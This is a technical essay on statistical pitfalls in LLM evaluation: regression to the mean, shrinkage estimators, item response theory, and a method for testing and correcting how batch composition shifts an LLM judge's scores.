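Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each in a fresh prompt. It has a 90% chance of getting each of 500 easier questions right and a 50% chance with each of 500 harder ones, so on one run it should fail about 50 of the easier questions and 250 of the harder ones. An evaluator collects these 300 failures as a "hard" subset and runs the same model on them again. It should now get about 45 of the easier questions and 125 of the harder ones right, raising its score on the subset from 0 to 57% even though the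 model and the questions are the same. On the 700 questions it got right the first time, its score should fall from 100% to 76%. If the evaluator had also changed the prompt between runs, they might well credit the new prompt with the improvement on the hard subset.

Graded scores regress in the same way. Suppose a judge rates the severity of 1,000 responses from 0 to 100, one per prompt. The true severities follow a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 12, and the judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 6. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √(12² + 6²), or 13.4. The top 5% of a bell curve averages 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so the 50 responses rated most severe should average about 67.7. The reliability of the ratings, which is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between responses, is 144/180, or 80%. If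 the judge rates the 50 responses again, they should keep 80% of their 27.7-point lead over the average and score about 62.1. If the judge's errors had a standard deviation of 12, the reliability would be 50%, and the average score of the top 50 would fall from 75.0 to 57.5.

Developers have the same problem when they try many prompts on a benchmark and report the best score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose repeatedly splitting a separate pool of questions, using one part to choose a prompt and the other to measure performance. In their experiments with eleven open models, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default.

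Thorndike (1942) explains that scores regress toward the average of the population the cases came from, which is not always the average of everything an evaluator has measured. If ninth- and twelfth-graders take an intelligence test and a reading test, a twelfth-grader whose intelligence score is above the average for both grades combined but below the twelfth-grade average will tend to do relatively better in reading. An evaluator who expects every high score to fall may therefore be wrong about items from a high-scoring group.

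### Kelley's formula

An analyst who expects a score to regress toward the average can adjust it in advance. In 1927, Truman Kelley described a formula for doing this with educational tests (Wainer, 2000, *Kelley's Paradox*). The formula estimates a person's true score, the average they would get if they took equivalent versions of the test an infinite number of times.

The derivation assumes that an observed score is the true score plus a random error, and that the errors average zero and are unrelated to the true scores. The best straight line for predicting true scores from observed scores then has the slope

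covariance of true and observed scores / variance of observed scores = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores = reliability.

The line passes through the group's average, because true and observed scores have the same average. So

estimated true score = group average + reliability × (observed score − group average)

= reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average.

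With a reliability of 0.8, an observed score of 90 becomes 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86 in a group averaging 70, and 88 in a group averaging 80.

This is the Bayesian observer's formula, with one minus the reliability as the weight on the average. But here an analyst applies it openly, after the scoring, and anyone who knows the reliability and the group average can recover the original score: (86 − 0.2 × 70) / 0.8 = 90.

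If a judge has already moved its scores toward the average, the analyst may adjust them a second time without noticing. Suppose a judge moves every score in a group one fifth of the way toward the group's average of 70, so that a 90 becomes an 86. Analysts often estimate reliability from the correlation between two runs, and Brennan (2012) notes in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* that this kind of rescaling doesn't change correlations. The analyst would still find a reliability of 0.8 and would lower the 86 to 82.8.

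When the reliability is 0.8, items that score 90 in a group averaging 70 should have true scores that average 86, so the formula gets these items right on average. But if an item's true score is 90, its observed scores will average 90 over many runs and its Kelley estimates only 86. Brennan counts this bias as a drawback of the method. The method also reduces the average squared error across the group to the reliability times its former value, which is a drop of a fifth in this example.

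As with the Bayesian observer, extreme items lose accuracy. For an item whose true score lies a distance *d* from the average, the expected squared error of the estimate is

reliability² × error variance + (1 − reliability)² × *d*².

In the severity example, the judge's errors had a standard deviation of 6, so the unadjusted scores have an expected squared error of 36. Kelley's formula lowers this error when *d* is less than 18, which means it improves the estimates for responses with a true severity between 22 and 58, about 87% of them, and makes the rest worse. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) reports a similar split in experiments that compare several versions of a product. Adjusting toward the average reduced the total error in every experiment and the individual error for roughly 85 to 90% of the versions.

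### When some scores are noisier than others

Kelley's formula gives every score the same weight, but a model's accuracy on ten questions is much less certain than its accuracy on 200. Empirical Bayes methods give each score its own weight. For a model's accuracy by topic, the formula is

weight on a topic's own score = variance between topics / (variance between topics + sampling variance of that score).

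The rest of the weight goes to the overall average. The method is called "empirical" because the analyst estimates the overall average and the variance between topics from the results themselves. *PEBS* (2026) applies the same formula to individual annotators.

Suppose a model averages 60% across topics, and its true accuracy varies between topics with a standard deviation of 10 points. It scores 90% on a topic with ten questions and 90% on another with 200. If the analyst calculates the sampling variance from the 60% average, the small topic's score gets a weight of 0.29 and the large topic's score gets 0.89, with the remaining weight in each case going to the average. The two 90% scores become estimates of 69% and 87%.

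Scores can also be moved toward a regression's prediction instead of a plain average. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato and Akpinar, 2024) combines a model's score on each topic with a prediction from a regression that uses the model's accuracy on other topics. On several datasets, the combination was consistently more precise than either the score or the prediction alone.

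Hierarchical models extend this to several levels at once, such as questions within benchmarks within domains. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes a framework from the UK AI Security Institute in which a low score on one reasoning benchmark informs the estimate for another. The paper estimates the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, as 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, mainly because most of them are reasoning questions, but the hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two domains.

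With thousands of answers, the estimates for the two domains stayed close to the raw scores. The published formulas assume beforehand that domains differ by roughly 0.1 in log-odds, which is two or three percentage points near 50%, but coding and reasoning were 37 points apart. With only ten answers per domain, that assumption would probably pull the two estimates almost together.

### When the group average is the wrong target

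Shrinkage can bias the estimate for a group that really is different. In one simulated drug trial scenario from *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), a drug works in the trial population overall but has no effect in one subgroup. The ordinary estimate for that subgroup was right on average, but one of the shrinkage methods made the drug look slightly effective there, with a bias of 0.09 on a logarithmic scale.

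In practice, researchers don't know which subgroup is different, so they look at the one with the worst result. The ordinary estimate overstated how bad that result was by 0.29, and the shrinkage method by only 0.11. Shrinkage also identified the right subgroup in 63% of simulations, compared with 51% for the ordinary estimate. An evaluator looking for a category of harm in which a chatbot's safeguards fail faces the same choice of method. Shrinkage should give fewer false alarms about the worst-looking category, but it will tend to understate a real failure that the evaluator had reason to suspect in advance.

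The choice of group can even reverse the direction of the adjustment. Suppose half of a red-teaming set concerns weapons, with an average severity of 80, and half concerns insults, with an average of 20. Within each category, the true severities have a standard deviation of 10, and so do the judge's errors. If a response about weapons gets a 75, adjusting it toward the whole set's average of 50 lowers it to 72.7, but adjusting it toward the weapons average raises it to 77.5. The choice of group also changes how much weight the original score gets, because the gap between the categories makes the ratings look 91% reliable across the whole set, but they are only 50% reliable within a category.

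Using separate averages can also change the ranking. A weapons response rated 50 becomes 65, while an insult rated 55 becomes 37.5. Brennan points out that a person has, in theory, as many Kelley estimates as groups they belong to. Using the category seems reasonable for estimating how severe a response is, because the category is evidence about severity, but much less reasonable when the score decides whether someone passes an exam or has a comment removed.

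Even closely related items may have an unhelpful average. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested several ways of shrinking probability forecasts toward the average of clusters of related questions, and none meaningfully improved accuracy, perhaps because related events can have very different probabilities. A candidate's chance of winning a primary is evidence about their chance of becoming president, but the two chances should not be equal.

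Some medical researchers deal with this by grouping subgroups that responded similarly and pooling only within each group, a method that *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) reviews. An evaluator could do the same with types of items. But if the evaluator forms the groups from the same noisy scores, an item that scored high by chance may be grouped with strong items, and its estimate will then remain somewhat too high.

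### Item response theory

The methods above do not by themselves account for how hard the questions are. A model that gets 70% on an easy set may be weaker than one that gets 50% on a hard set. Item response theory tries to separate the two by estimating the difficulty of every question and the ability of every model together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model,

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^(difficulty − ability)).

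A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table of right and wrong answers.

Predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and difficulty would change none of them. Analysts therefore have to choose a zero point, often the average ability of the models tested. Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and a question has a difficulty of 1. If a model with an ability of 4 replaces the weakest one, the average ability rises to 1.67. Resetting the zero point to this average changes the question's difficulty to −0.67, so the same question now looks easy for the average model.

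This shift is harmless if the analyst notices it, because it is the same for every question. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) notes that Rasch difficulties estimated from different suitable groups of test-takers differ only by such a constant, but that this property is weaker in more complex models.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use one of those more complex models, in which questions also differ in how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. They used the results of 102 language models to estimate the properties of the questions in six benchmarks. Their method then gives each new model one question at a time, choosing the one that should reveal most about its ability. This is usually a question whose difficulty is close to the current estimate of the model's ability. They tested the method by using a model's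 score on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same capability. With ten questions per benchmark, the predictions were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for accuracy on ten random questions. With 500 questions, the average errors were 8.3 and 9.1 places, respectively.

The share of correct answers means little in such a test. A weak model and a strong one may both get about half of their questions right, because the strong one gets harder questions. To interpret the raw answers, a reader also needs the estimated difficulties, which depend on the 102 models. Questions that none of those models solved all get effectively the same maximum difficulty, so the method can't distinguish harder ones from easier ones when a better model comes along. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend regular updates, which may change an older model's ability score even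 though its answers stay the same.

Item response theory can also involve shrinkage. Hofmann and colleagues combine a model's answers with a prior expectation about its ability, and this prior has more influence when the model has answered few questions. Estimates of question difficulty are uncertain too, because they are based on few language models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large samples of people. It proposes also using the probabilities that some models assign to each answer option, which contain more information than whether an answer is right or wrong.

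Estimated difficulties may differ from what people consider difficult. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) fitted a related kind of statistical model to the results of 22 language models. The estimated difficulties of a set of graduate-level science questions were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels, according to *New Report*, a summary by NIST, the US standards agency that published the work. People and language models may find different questions hard, or the labels may be wrong for people too.

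The pool of questions can also change what an ability score measures. If a pool mixes coding and reasoning questions, a single ability score reflects both skills, and adding coding questions gives coding more weight. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they fitted one ability scale to all six benchmarks, so they kept a separate scale for each.

Still, accuracy alone can be even harder to compare. The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that grew over time. Older models attempted its first 713 or 880 problems, while newer ones attempted all 1,055. Their percentages therefore come from different sets of problems, and modeling the difficulty of each problem can help put them on one scale.

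### Scores that remove the average

Some common scores express an item's position in its set. A z-score is the item's distance from the set's average, divided by the set's standard deviation. A percentile is the share of the set that scores lower. Unlike shrinkage, these scores remove the set's average. The table shows a response with a raw severity of 60 in two sets. In both sets, the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 and have a reliability of 0.8.

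| Set average | Raw rating | Kelley estimate | z-score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 56 | +2 | 98 |
| 70 | 60 | 62 | −1 | 16 |

The Kelley estimate is higher in the more severe set, as under assimilation, while the z-score and percentile are lower, as under contrast. An evaluator who confuses the two kinds of adjustment would get the direction of the set's influence wrong.

An analyst can use z-scores and percentiles to find the worst responses in a set, but not to tell whether a chatbot has become safer. If every response became 20 points less severe, recalculating these scores within the new set would give the same numbers as before. These scores can also hide an earlier adjustment. If an analyst shrinks every rating toward the set's average using the same weight and then converts the results to z-scores, the z-scores are the same as those of the raw ratings.

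### What to ask for in a report

A reader should ask for the raw scores, the adjustment, and the group whose average the analyst used. The adjustment may not be called shrinkage, so it helps to ask whether the analysis used a prior, a penalty or a hierarchical model. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), for example, describes software for assessing LLM judges that penalises large estimates, which amounts to shrinking items' scores toward zero. NIST argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they used and disclose its assumptions. Without the raw score or the group average, even a simple Kelley estimate is ambiguous. With a reliability of 0.8, a reported 86 could be a raw score of 90 in a group averaging 70 or a raw score of 85 in a group averaging 90.

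## How to test whether composition is shifting scores

An evaluator can test a judge by placing the same items among weak neighbours and among strong ones, then checking whether the items' scores follow the neighbours' average. The threshold priming experiments used a similar design, but they didn't score the items alone and always put the target items last. The procedure below also scores each item alone and randomizes the items' positions. It works for any judge that sees several items in one prompt or conversation.

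### Scoring every item alone

The evaluator first has the judge score each item several times, on its own in a fresh prompt, using the same model version and settings as in the batches. The average of these runs is the isolated score, and their spread shows how noisy the judge is. At the judge's least random setting the runs will be almost identical, so slightly rewording the instructions between runs gives a better estimate of its uncertainty.

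When Xie and Alanwar reworded their single-item prompt, the share of items on which its results differed from the majority of fifteen batches changed by −4.5 to +1.7 percentage points, depending on the model and task. An evaluator should therefore settle on one wording before looking at any batched scores.

It also helps to choose the items using half of the runs and calculate their isolated scores from the other half, because items chosen for extreme scores tend to land closer to the average when scored again (regression to the mean). If two sets seem to average 3 and 7 but really average 3.4 and 6.6, they differ by 3.2 points instead of 4, and an evaluator who uses the 4-point difference will underestimate the neighbours' influence by a fifth.

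### Building the sets

On a scale from 0 to 10, the evaluator might pick targets that score between 2 and 8 when rated alone, then draw neighbours from a separate pool to make sets averaging 3, 5 and 7. Each target goes into several sets at each average, with different neighbours each time, so that one odd neighbour can't determine the result. All sets should have the same number of items and about the same length, because either can shift scores by itself.

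The test needs the sets averaging 3 and 7, because in a set averaging 5, a pull toward the set's average looks the same as a pull toward the midpoint of the scale.

A separate group of sets keeps the average at 5 and varies the range, with neighbours between 4 and 6 in the narrow sets and between 0 and 10 in the wide ones. The two main theories make opposite predictions for a target worth 7. The Bayesian account predicts a lower score in a narrow set than in a wide one, because a set of similar items pulls scores harder toward its average. Range-frequency theory predicts a higher score in the narrow set, because the target is the best item there.

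The evaluator can also change the average while keeping the target's rank and the ends of the range fixed. For example, a target worth 5 ranks second whether its neighbours are worth 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9 or 1, 4, 4, 4 and 9, but the neighbours' average rises from 2.6 in the first set to 4.4 in the second. A judge that moves scores toward the average should score the target higher in the second set, while one that follows range-frequency theory should give it the same score in both.

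The order within each set should be random, and every target should appear early, in the middle and late about equally often. Recording the item just before each target makes it possible to check whether the judge reacts to the whole set or mostly to the previous item.

Finally, the evaluator reruns some batches unchanged, some with renamed item labels and some with a reworded instruction. These reruns show how much scores move when nothing relevant has changed. The edits have to be made to batches because they can have much smaller effects on single-item prompts. When the Granite model graded short answers in Xie and Alanwar's experiment, renaming the labels changed 1.6% of its decisions on single items and 6.0% in batches.

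### The regression

The evaluator then fits this model to the targets' scores:

score of item *i* in batch *b* = item effect + *β* × average isolated score of its neighbours + slot effect + error

The item effect is a separate constant for each target. It accounts for the target's own quality, any fixed pull toward the midpoint, and any general change in strictness that comes with batching. The slot effect is a separate constant for each position in the prompt. With both effects accounted for, *β* is the change in a target's score when its neighbours' average rises by one point. A positive *β* means assimilation and a negative one means contrast.

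This *β* is almost the same as the weight *w* in the assimilation formula. They differ only because the formula's set average includes the item itself, so in a batch of 25 a *w* of 0.25 corresponds to a *β* of 0.24. To test for carry-over, the evaluator can add the preceding item's isolated score to the regression. If *β* then shrinks to nearly zero, the judge was probably reacting to the preceding item.

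A simpler analysis is to plot batched scores against isolated ones and look at the slope. A slope below one means the batched scores are compressed, but any of the lookalikes described earlier could be the cause, including noise. If isolated scores have a reliability of 0.8, the slope will be 0.8 even for a judge that scores items in batches exactly as it scores them alone.

### A worked example

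The numbers in this table are invented. Each batched score is a target's average score across many batches, with its positions balanced so that position effects cancel out.

| Target | Alone | Neighbours average 3 | Neighbours average 5 | Neighbours average 7 | Highest set minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 6 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
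| D | 8 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | 5 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 0.4 |

Because the three neighbour averages are evenly spaced, the regression slope can be calculated from the weak and strong neighbours alone. The targets score 0.4 points higher among the strong neighbours than among the weak ones, and the neighbours' averages differ by 4 points, so *β* = 0.4 / 4 = 0.10, which indicates slight assimilation by this judge.

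An evaluator who had run only the sets averaging 5 would have overestimated the effect of composition. In those sets, the slope of batched scores on isolated scores is 0.68, which would suggest that scores are pulled about a third of the way toward the set's average. A pull that strong should have raised the targets' scores by about 1.3 points when the neighbours' average went from 3 to 7, but they rose by only 0.4. Most of the compression must therefore come from something that does not depend on the neighbours, such as a pull toward the midpoint.

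The four differences in the last column have a standard deviation of 0.18, which gives *β* a standard error of 0.023. With only four targets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.17, assuming the targets were in separate batches.

With a pass mark of 5.5, target C fails when its neighbours are weak and passes otherwise, while the decisions for the other three targets never change. In these data, the average shift is 0.4 points and one decision in four changes.

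### Using the neighbours' scores from the same batch

The neighbours' isolated scores are better for this test than the scores they received in the batch. Batch scores raise a problem familiar to economists who study how classmates or colleagues affect each other. If two people in a group behave alike, each may have influenced the other, and the data can't show how much influence ran in which direction. Charles Manski called this the reflection problem.

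Suppose two items each move the other's score by *β* times its deviation from its usual value, and their random errors are independent and equally large:

deviation of item 1 = *β* × deviation of item 2 + error 1

deviation of item 2 = *β* × deviation of item 1 + error 2

Solving the two equations and regressing one deviation on the other gives a slope of 2*β* / (1 + *β*²). If *β* is 0.25, the slope is 0.47, nearly double the true influence.

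Shared errors are a bigger problem, because they can make items seem to influence one another when they don't. Suppose a judge is a little lenient in some batches and strict in others, shifting all scores in a batch by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The items' own errors also have a standard deviation of 0.5, and their true qualities have a standard deviation of 2. In random batches of 25, regressing each item's deviation from its usual score on the scores of the other items in its batch gives a slope of 0.59, although no item has influenced another. Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo (2007), in *Peer Effects in the Workplace*, point to a similar problem in a study of college room-mates. A student's grades rose by 0.120 points for each extra point in the room-mate's grades, but by only 0.068 once the analysis allowed for differences between dormitories.

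Isolated scores avoid both problems because the evaluator measures them outside the batch. The resulting *β* still combines the influence of the neighbours' texts with that of the scores the judge gave them, and the two can work against each other. *Estimation and Inference for Peer Effects under Conditional Random Assignment* (Zeng, 2026) studied the personalities of university students in randomly formed study groups. For traits where classmates had a positive effect overall, the estimates suggest that the classmates' earlier characteristics raised a student's score, while their current scores partly offset this. Similarly, the neighbours' texts might push a judge's score for an item away from theirs while their scores pull it closer, leaving *β* near zero.

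Zeng's method separates the two statistically and comes with software for R and Stata, but it assumes that random errors are independent, which a shared shift in leniency would violate. With a language model, it is safer to edit the earlier verdicts and leave the texts unchanged, as Xie and Alanwar did.

### Drawing neighbours from a small pool

An item can't be its own neighbour, and this alone makes its quality negatively correlated with its neighbours' quality. Guryan and colleagues illustrate this with four people of abilities 1, 2, 3 and 4 who are paired at random. The weakest person's partner has an average ability of 3 and the strongest person's partner has an average ability of 2, so stronger people seem to attract weaker partners even though the pairing is random.

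If an evaluator randomly divides a pool of *n* items into batches of *k*, a regression of an item's isolated score on its neighbours' average has an expected slope of about

−(*k* − 1) / (*n* − *k* + 1).

For the four people this is −1/3. For 2,000 items in batches of 25 it is a negligible −0.01, but for 100 items in batches of 25 it is −0.32. Even if the judge ignored neighbours completely and gave every item its isolated score, an evaluator who regressed the batched scores of those 100 items on their neighbours' averages, without item effects, would find what looks like strong contrast.

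Guryan and colleagues simulated this with random groups of three golfers from pools of about 45. The average slope was −0.046, and a standard test wrongly rejected random grouping more than 18% of the time instead of 5%. With pools ten times as large, the rate was 5.4%. In *Exclusion Bias in the Estimation of Peer Effects*, Caeyers and Fafchamps (2016) report that ignoring this bias would have led to wrong inferences in both datasets they analysed.

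Drawing neighbours from a pool that contains none of the targets avoids the problem. If targets and neighbours come from the same pool, estimating a separate effect for each item removes the bias, as long as every target appears in several batches and the neighbours' averages come from isolated runs. The evaluator can't estimate these effects if each item appears only once. Many statistical packages offer random item effects, which assume that an item's quality is unrelated to its neighbours' quality. That assumption is false here, so part of the bias remains.

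A constant for each group of items cannot replace a constant for each item. *Exclusion bias in empirical social interaction models* (Caeyers, 2014) shows that adding effects for whole clusters can make the bias worse. Guryan and colleagues propose adding the average of everyone else in the pool to the regression, but this works only if the pools differ enough. In a single pool, that average is an exact function of the item's own score, so the evaluator should control for the item's isolated score instead.

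### Shifts that don't show up in the average

A target near the top of the scale has little room to score higher. If the judge's impression of it is 9.6 among weak neighbours and 10.4 among strong ones, but the scale stops at 10, the written scores can't differ by more than 0.4, half of the real shift. The procedure therefore uses targets with isolated scores between 2 and 8.

Coarse scales also hide shifts. A judge limited to whole numbers may give a 4 whether its unrounded score would be 3.6 or 4.4. If the model's provider reveals the probability of each possible score, the evaluator can average the scores, weighted by probability, so that a 70% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 5 count as 4.3. In Xie and Alanwar's earlier work on borderline Chinese comments, GLM-4's verdicts seemed not to depend on whether the neighbours were benign or harmful. Its probabilities did shift, but they rarely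 reached the cut-off. If the probabilities aren't available, averaging repeated runs at a more random setting gives a rough substitute.

Opposite shifts can also cancel out. If *β* is 0.2 for half of the items and −0.2 for the other half, the overall estimate is zero. Estimating *β* separately for weak and strong targets and for different topics can reveal this. In the threshold priming experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o's scores for a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation shifted against the general trend, whether four or eight targets followed four earlier passages. An evaluator who suspects cancellation can compare the average absolute shift between weak and strong sets with the average absolute shift from renaming the labels. If the first is clearly larger and *β* is near zero, neighbouring items affect scores but not in a consistent direction.

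### How many batches the test needs

Random batches are an inefficient way to estimate *β* because their averages are so similar. If isolated scores have a standard deviation of 2, batches built to average either 3 or 7 give the same precision as random batches of 25, but only about one twenty-fourth as many are needed.

The number of batches needed also depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a target's score varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 1, and each batch contains one target. To have an 80% chance of detecting a *β* of 0.25 at the 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 16 batches with weak neighbours and 16 with strong ones. For a *β* of 0.05, the evaluator needs about 390 of each.

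Putting several targets in each batch saves money, but less than one might expect. Targets in the same batch share almost the same neighbours and any shift in leniency, so they are not independent observations. The number of scores the evaluator needs grows by a factor of

1 + (targets per batch − 1) × correlation between their errors.

With five targets per batch and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so detecting the small effect takes about 345 batches. That is fewer than the 780 needed with one target per batch, but more than the 156 that would be enough if targets in the same batch were uncorrelated. The standard errors have to account for this correlation by treating the batch as the unit, and they should also account for the same target appearing in many batches.

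Randomization inference also handles shared errors. *Randomization Inference for Peer Effects* (2018) develops it for people who influence one another. The evaluator shuffles the labels "weak", "middle" and "strong" among whole batches, following the original assignment procedure, then recalculates *β*, and repeats this several thousand times. If the real *β* is larger in absolute value than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

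It is sensible to test the analysis on simulated scores with a known answer before running any of these batches. Xie and Alanwar did this for their split into order, slot and membership. In their simulated data, order accounted for 0.11 of the differences between batches and membership for 0.24. Their method's estimates were 0.13 and 0.24 on average.

The results should list score shifts and changed decisions separately. The score results should include *β* with its confidence interval and the average difference between batched and isolated scores. The decision results should include how many items went from fail to pass, and how many from pass to fail, when the neighbours got stronger. They should also include how many decisions changed when the evaluator reran the same batches, since noise flips some decisions even if composition has no effect.

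If the test finds no effect, the confidence interval shows how large an effect it could have missed. Guryan and colleagues found that professional golfers did not play significantly better beside better partners. They also reported that they could rule out an effect larger than 0.045 strokes for each stroke of difference in the partners' ability.

### Auditing existing logs

After scoring is finished, an evaluator can still audit it if the logs show which items shared a prompt or conversation, their order, the date and the model version.

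The first step is to check whether the mix of items in each batch was as good as random. The evaluator picks a feature fixed before the judging, such as a human label or the length of the text, and tests whether its value for an item is related to its average for the other items in the batch. *Peer Effects in Labor Market Training* (2022) does this for job-seekers on training courses. After controlling for the type of course, the date and the average at each training provider, it finds almost no relation between a participant's employability and that of the others on the course, with coefficients between −0.002 and 0.001.

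The test can detect sorting. Golf tournaments group players at random only within categories based on past results, and when Guryan and colleagues left the categories out, the coefficient rose to 0.159. In a judge's logs, the categories might be topics, customers or days. The small-pool bias makes the expected coefficient under random grouping slightly negative. The evaluator can find the right benchmark by shuffling the logged items among the batches within each category many times and recomputing the coefficient each time.

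If the batches pass this check, the evaluator scores each item alone with the model version that produced the logged scores. The evaluator then regresses each item's logged score on its own isolated score and its neighbours' average isolated score. The item's own isolated score replaces the item effect because most items appear in the logs only once. If that model version is no longer available, human labels or another model's isolated scores can serve as a rougher measure of quality.

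Batches of similar items bias this regression even when the items don't influence each other's scores. In the earlier example of Kelley's formula, a weapons response rated 75 had an estimated true severity of 77.5 because its category averaged 80. When the judge scores such a response again among other weapons responses, the score will tend to rise, and the regression will show assimilation. *Measurement Error and Peer Effects in Networks* finds that this kind of noise typically inflates estimates of how much people affect each other.

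Comparing a score with items the judge had not yet read can expose such false effects. In a conversation that presents items one at a time, later items can't influence earlier scores. When several items share a prompt, the evaluator can use the next batch instead, provided it ran separately. If a score correlates as strongly with the next batch's average as with its own batch's, sorting or drift over time probably explains both correlations. Guryan and colleagues used a similar check for golf, comparing players with groups a few holes ahead or behind to see how much of the similarity in scores came from shared weather.

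An experiment can remove doubts that remain after even a careful audit. Batches that look random in text length and human labels may still differ in something nobody recorded, such as how vague the answers were. The logs also rarely contain sets with the same average but different ranges, so they can't show which feature of the composition matters. And if the batches were random, their averages may vary too little to be informative. With 2,000 items in batches of 25, and the same spread and noise as in the calculations above, the confidence interval for *β* is at best about ±0.11. Placing 50 of those items once among neighbours averaging 3 and once among neighbours averaging 7, with one target per batch, would give about the same precision without the risk that items were sorted into batches non-randomly.

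## How to reduce or correct the shift

An evaluator who finds a shift can either keep the other items out of the judge's input or leave them in and try to undo their influence. Keeping them out works better and is now inexpensive.

### One item per prompt

Scoring each item in a fresh prompt prevents the other items' texts, the earlier verdicts and the item's position from influencing its score. Repeating the instructions for every item requires extra computation, but prefix caching avoids most of it. When a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later tokens. According to OpenAI's documentation, its servers can save these results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins with exactly the same text. Each token's results depend only on the text up to that point, so the results saved for the instructions contain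 nothing from the items that came after them.

If the instructions have *S* tokens, each item has *L* tokens, and a cached token costs a fraction *c* of the normal price, Xie and Alanwar give the input cost per item as

one item per prompt, cached instructions: *c* × *S* + *L*

*k* items per prompt, no cache: *S* / *k* + *L*

Separate prompts are therefore cheaper than uncached batches when *c* is below 1/*k*. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* put *c* at 0.05 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.1 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, so the two methods cost the same at 20 items per batch with Sonnet and 10 with Haiku. The table shows the cost of scoring 100,000 items, with 1,000 tokens of instructions, 100 tokens per item and 10 tokens per verdict, excluding the small charge for writing the cache.

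| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One item, no cache | $230.00 | $11.50 |
| One item, cached instructions | $40.00 | $2.50 |
| 25 items, no cache | $38.00 | $1.90 |
| 25 items, cached instructions | $30.40 | $1.54 |

With caching, giving each item its own prompt costs at most $10 more per 100,000 items. Anthropic's Batch API also halves token prices for requests that can wait. Despite its name, it does not combine items into one prompt. If the judge writes 500 tokens of reasoning about each item, that output alone costs $500 with Sonnet, and putting several items in one prompt saves nothing on it unless the model reasons less about each item.

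Caching works only if everything the prompts share, including the request for a score, comes before the item. Xie and Alanwar's prompts end with the request, so they would need reordering. The shared text must also be at least 512 tokens long for these two Claude models on Amazon's cloud, according to AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference*, and at least 1,024 tokens long for OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 on. The 1,000-token instructions in the example would fall just short of OpenAI's minimum. Adding 24 tokens of useful text would make them long enough, and each reuse would then cost as much as 102 ordinary tokens, or half that on some models. In its automatic mode, OpenAI may also charge 25% extra to cache the item's text, which no later request will reuse. Evaluators can avoid this charge by marking the end of the instructions as the only point to cache.

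Evaluators should write the rubric and choose any examples using items outside the set, then leave both unchanged. A fresh prompt does not help if the set has already influenced the instructions.

### Attention masks

An attention mask stops a model from using certain earlier tokens when it processes a later one. With the right mask, an evaluator could put 25 items in one prompt and still get 25 independent verdicts. Under the conditions Xie and Alanwar set out, each item and its verdict may draw only on the shared instructions and that item. Neither the item's label nor the position numbers that mark where its tokens stand may depend on the item's slot in the prompt. In practice, the model has to number every item as if it came directly after the instructions. It then computes the same result for each item as it would if that item were alone in the prompt, apart from rounding.

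Some existing masks don't meet these conditions. They keep the items apart while the model reads them, but the verdicts it writes afterwards can draw on all of them. Masks also require control over how the model runs, so they are mainly an option for people who host open models themselves. Those people can cache instructions of any length with almost no extra computation, so a mask may not save them much.

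### If the items stay in batches

Telling the judge to ignore the other items is the easiest fix to try, but it is unreliable. Xie and Alanwar's grading prompt already told models to grade each answer on its own, and the evidence that personality prompts reduce priming is weak. An instruction can even make a bias worse. Padolsey reports in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* that, with one style of labels, telling models to avoid position bias increased their preference for the second of two options by more than 5 percentage points.

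Arranging the batches carefully does more, but each arrangement leaves something behind:

| Arrangement | What it evens out | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One batch in random order | Any systematic advantage of one group of items from its position | Random effects of slot, order and neighbours on each score |
| Balanced batches | Differences in average quality between batches | Effects of slot and order, and any pull toward or away from the set's average |
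| Several orders of the same batch | Slot and order | The effect of which items share the batch |
| Several random batches | Slot, order and the particular neighbours | Any pull toward or away from the set's average, and other lasting differences from isolated scores |

An evaluator can balance batches by sorting the items by a rough first score and assigning them to batches in turn, so that each batch gets a similar mix of weak and strong items. But scores can still shift toward the whole set's average. If the judge moves every score a quarter of the way toward the batch's average, an item worth 8 in a set averaging 5 will get about 7.25 in every balanced batch. Averaging the item's scores over many random batches also gives about 7.25, because the batches' averages centre on the set's average.

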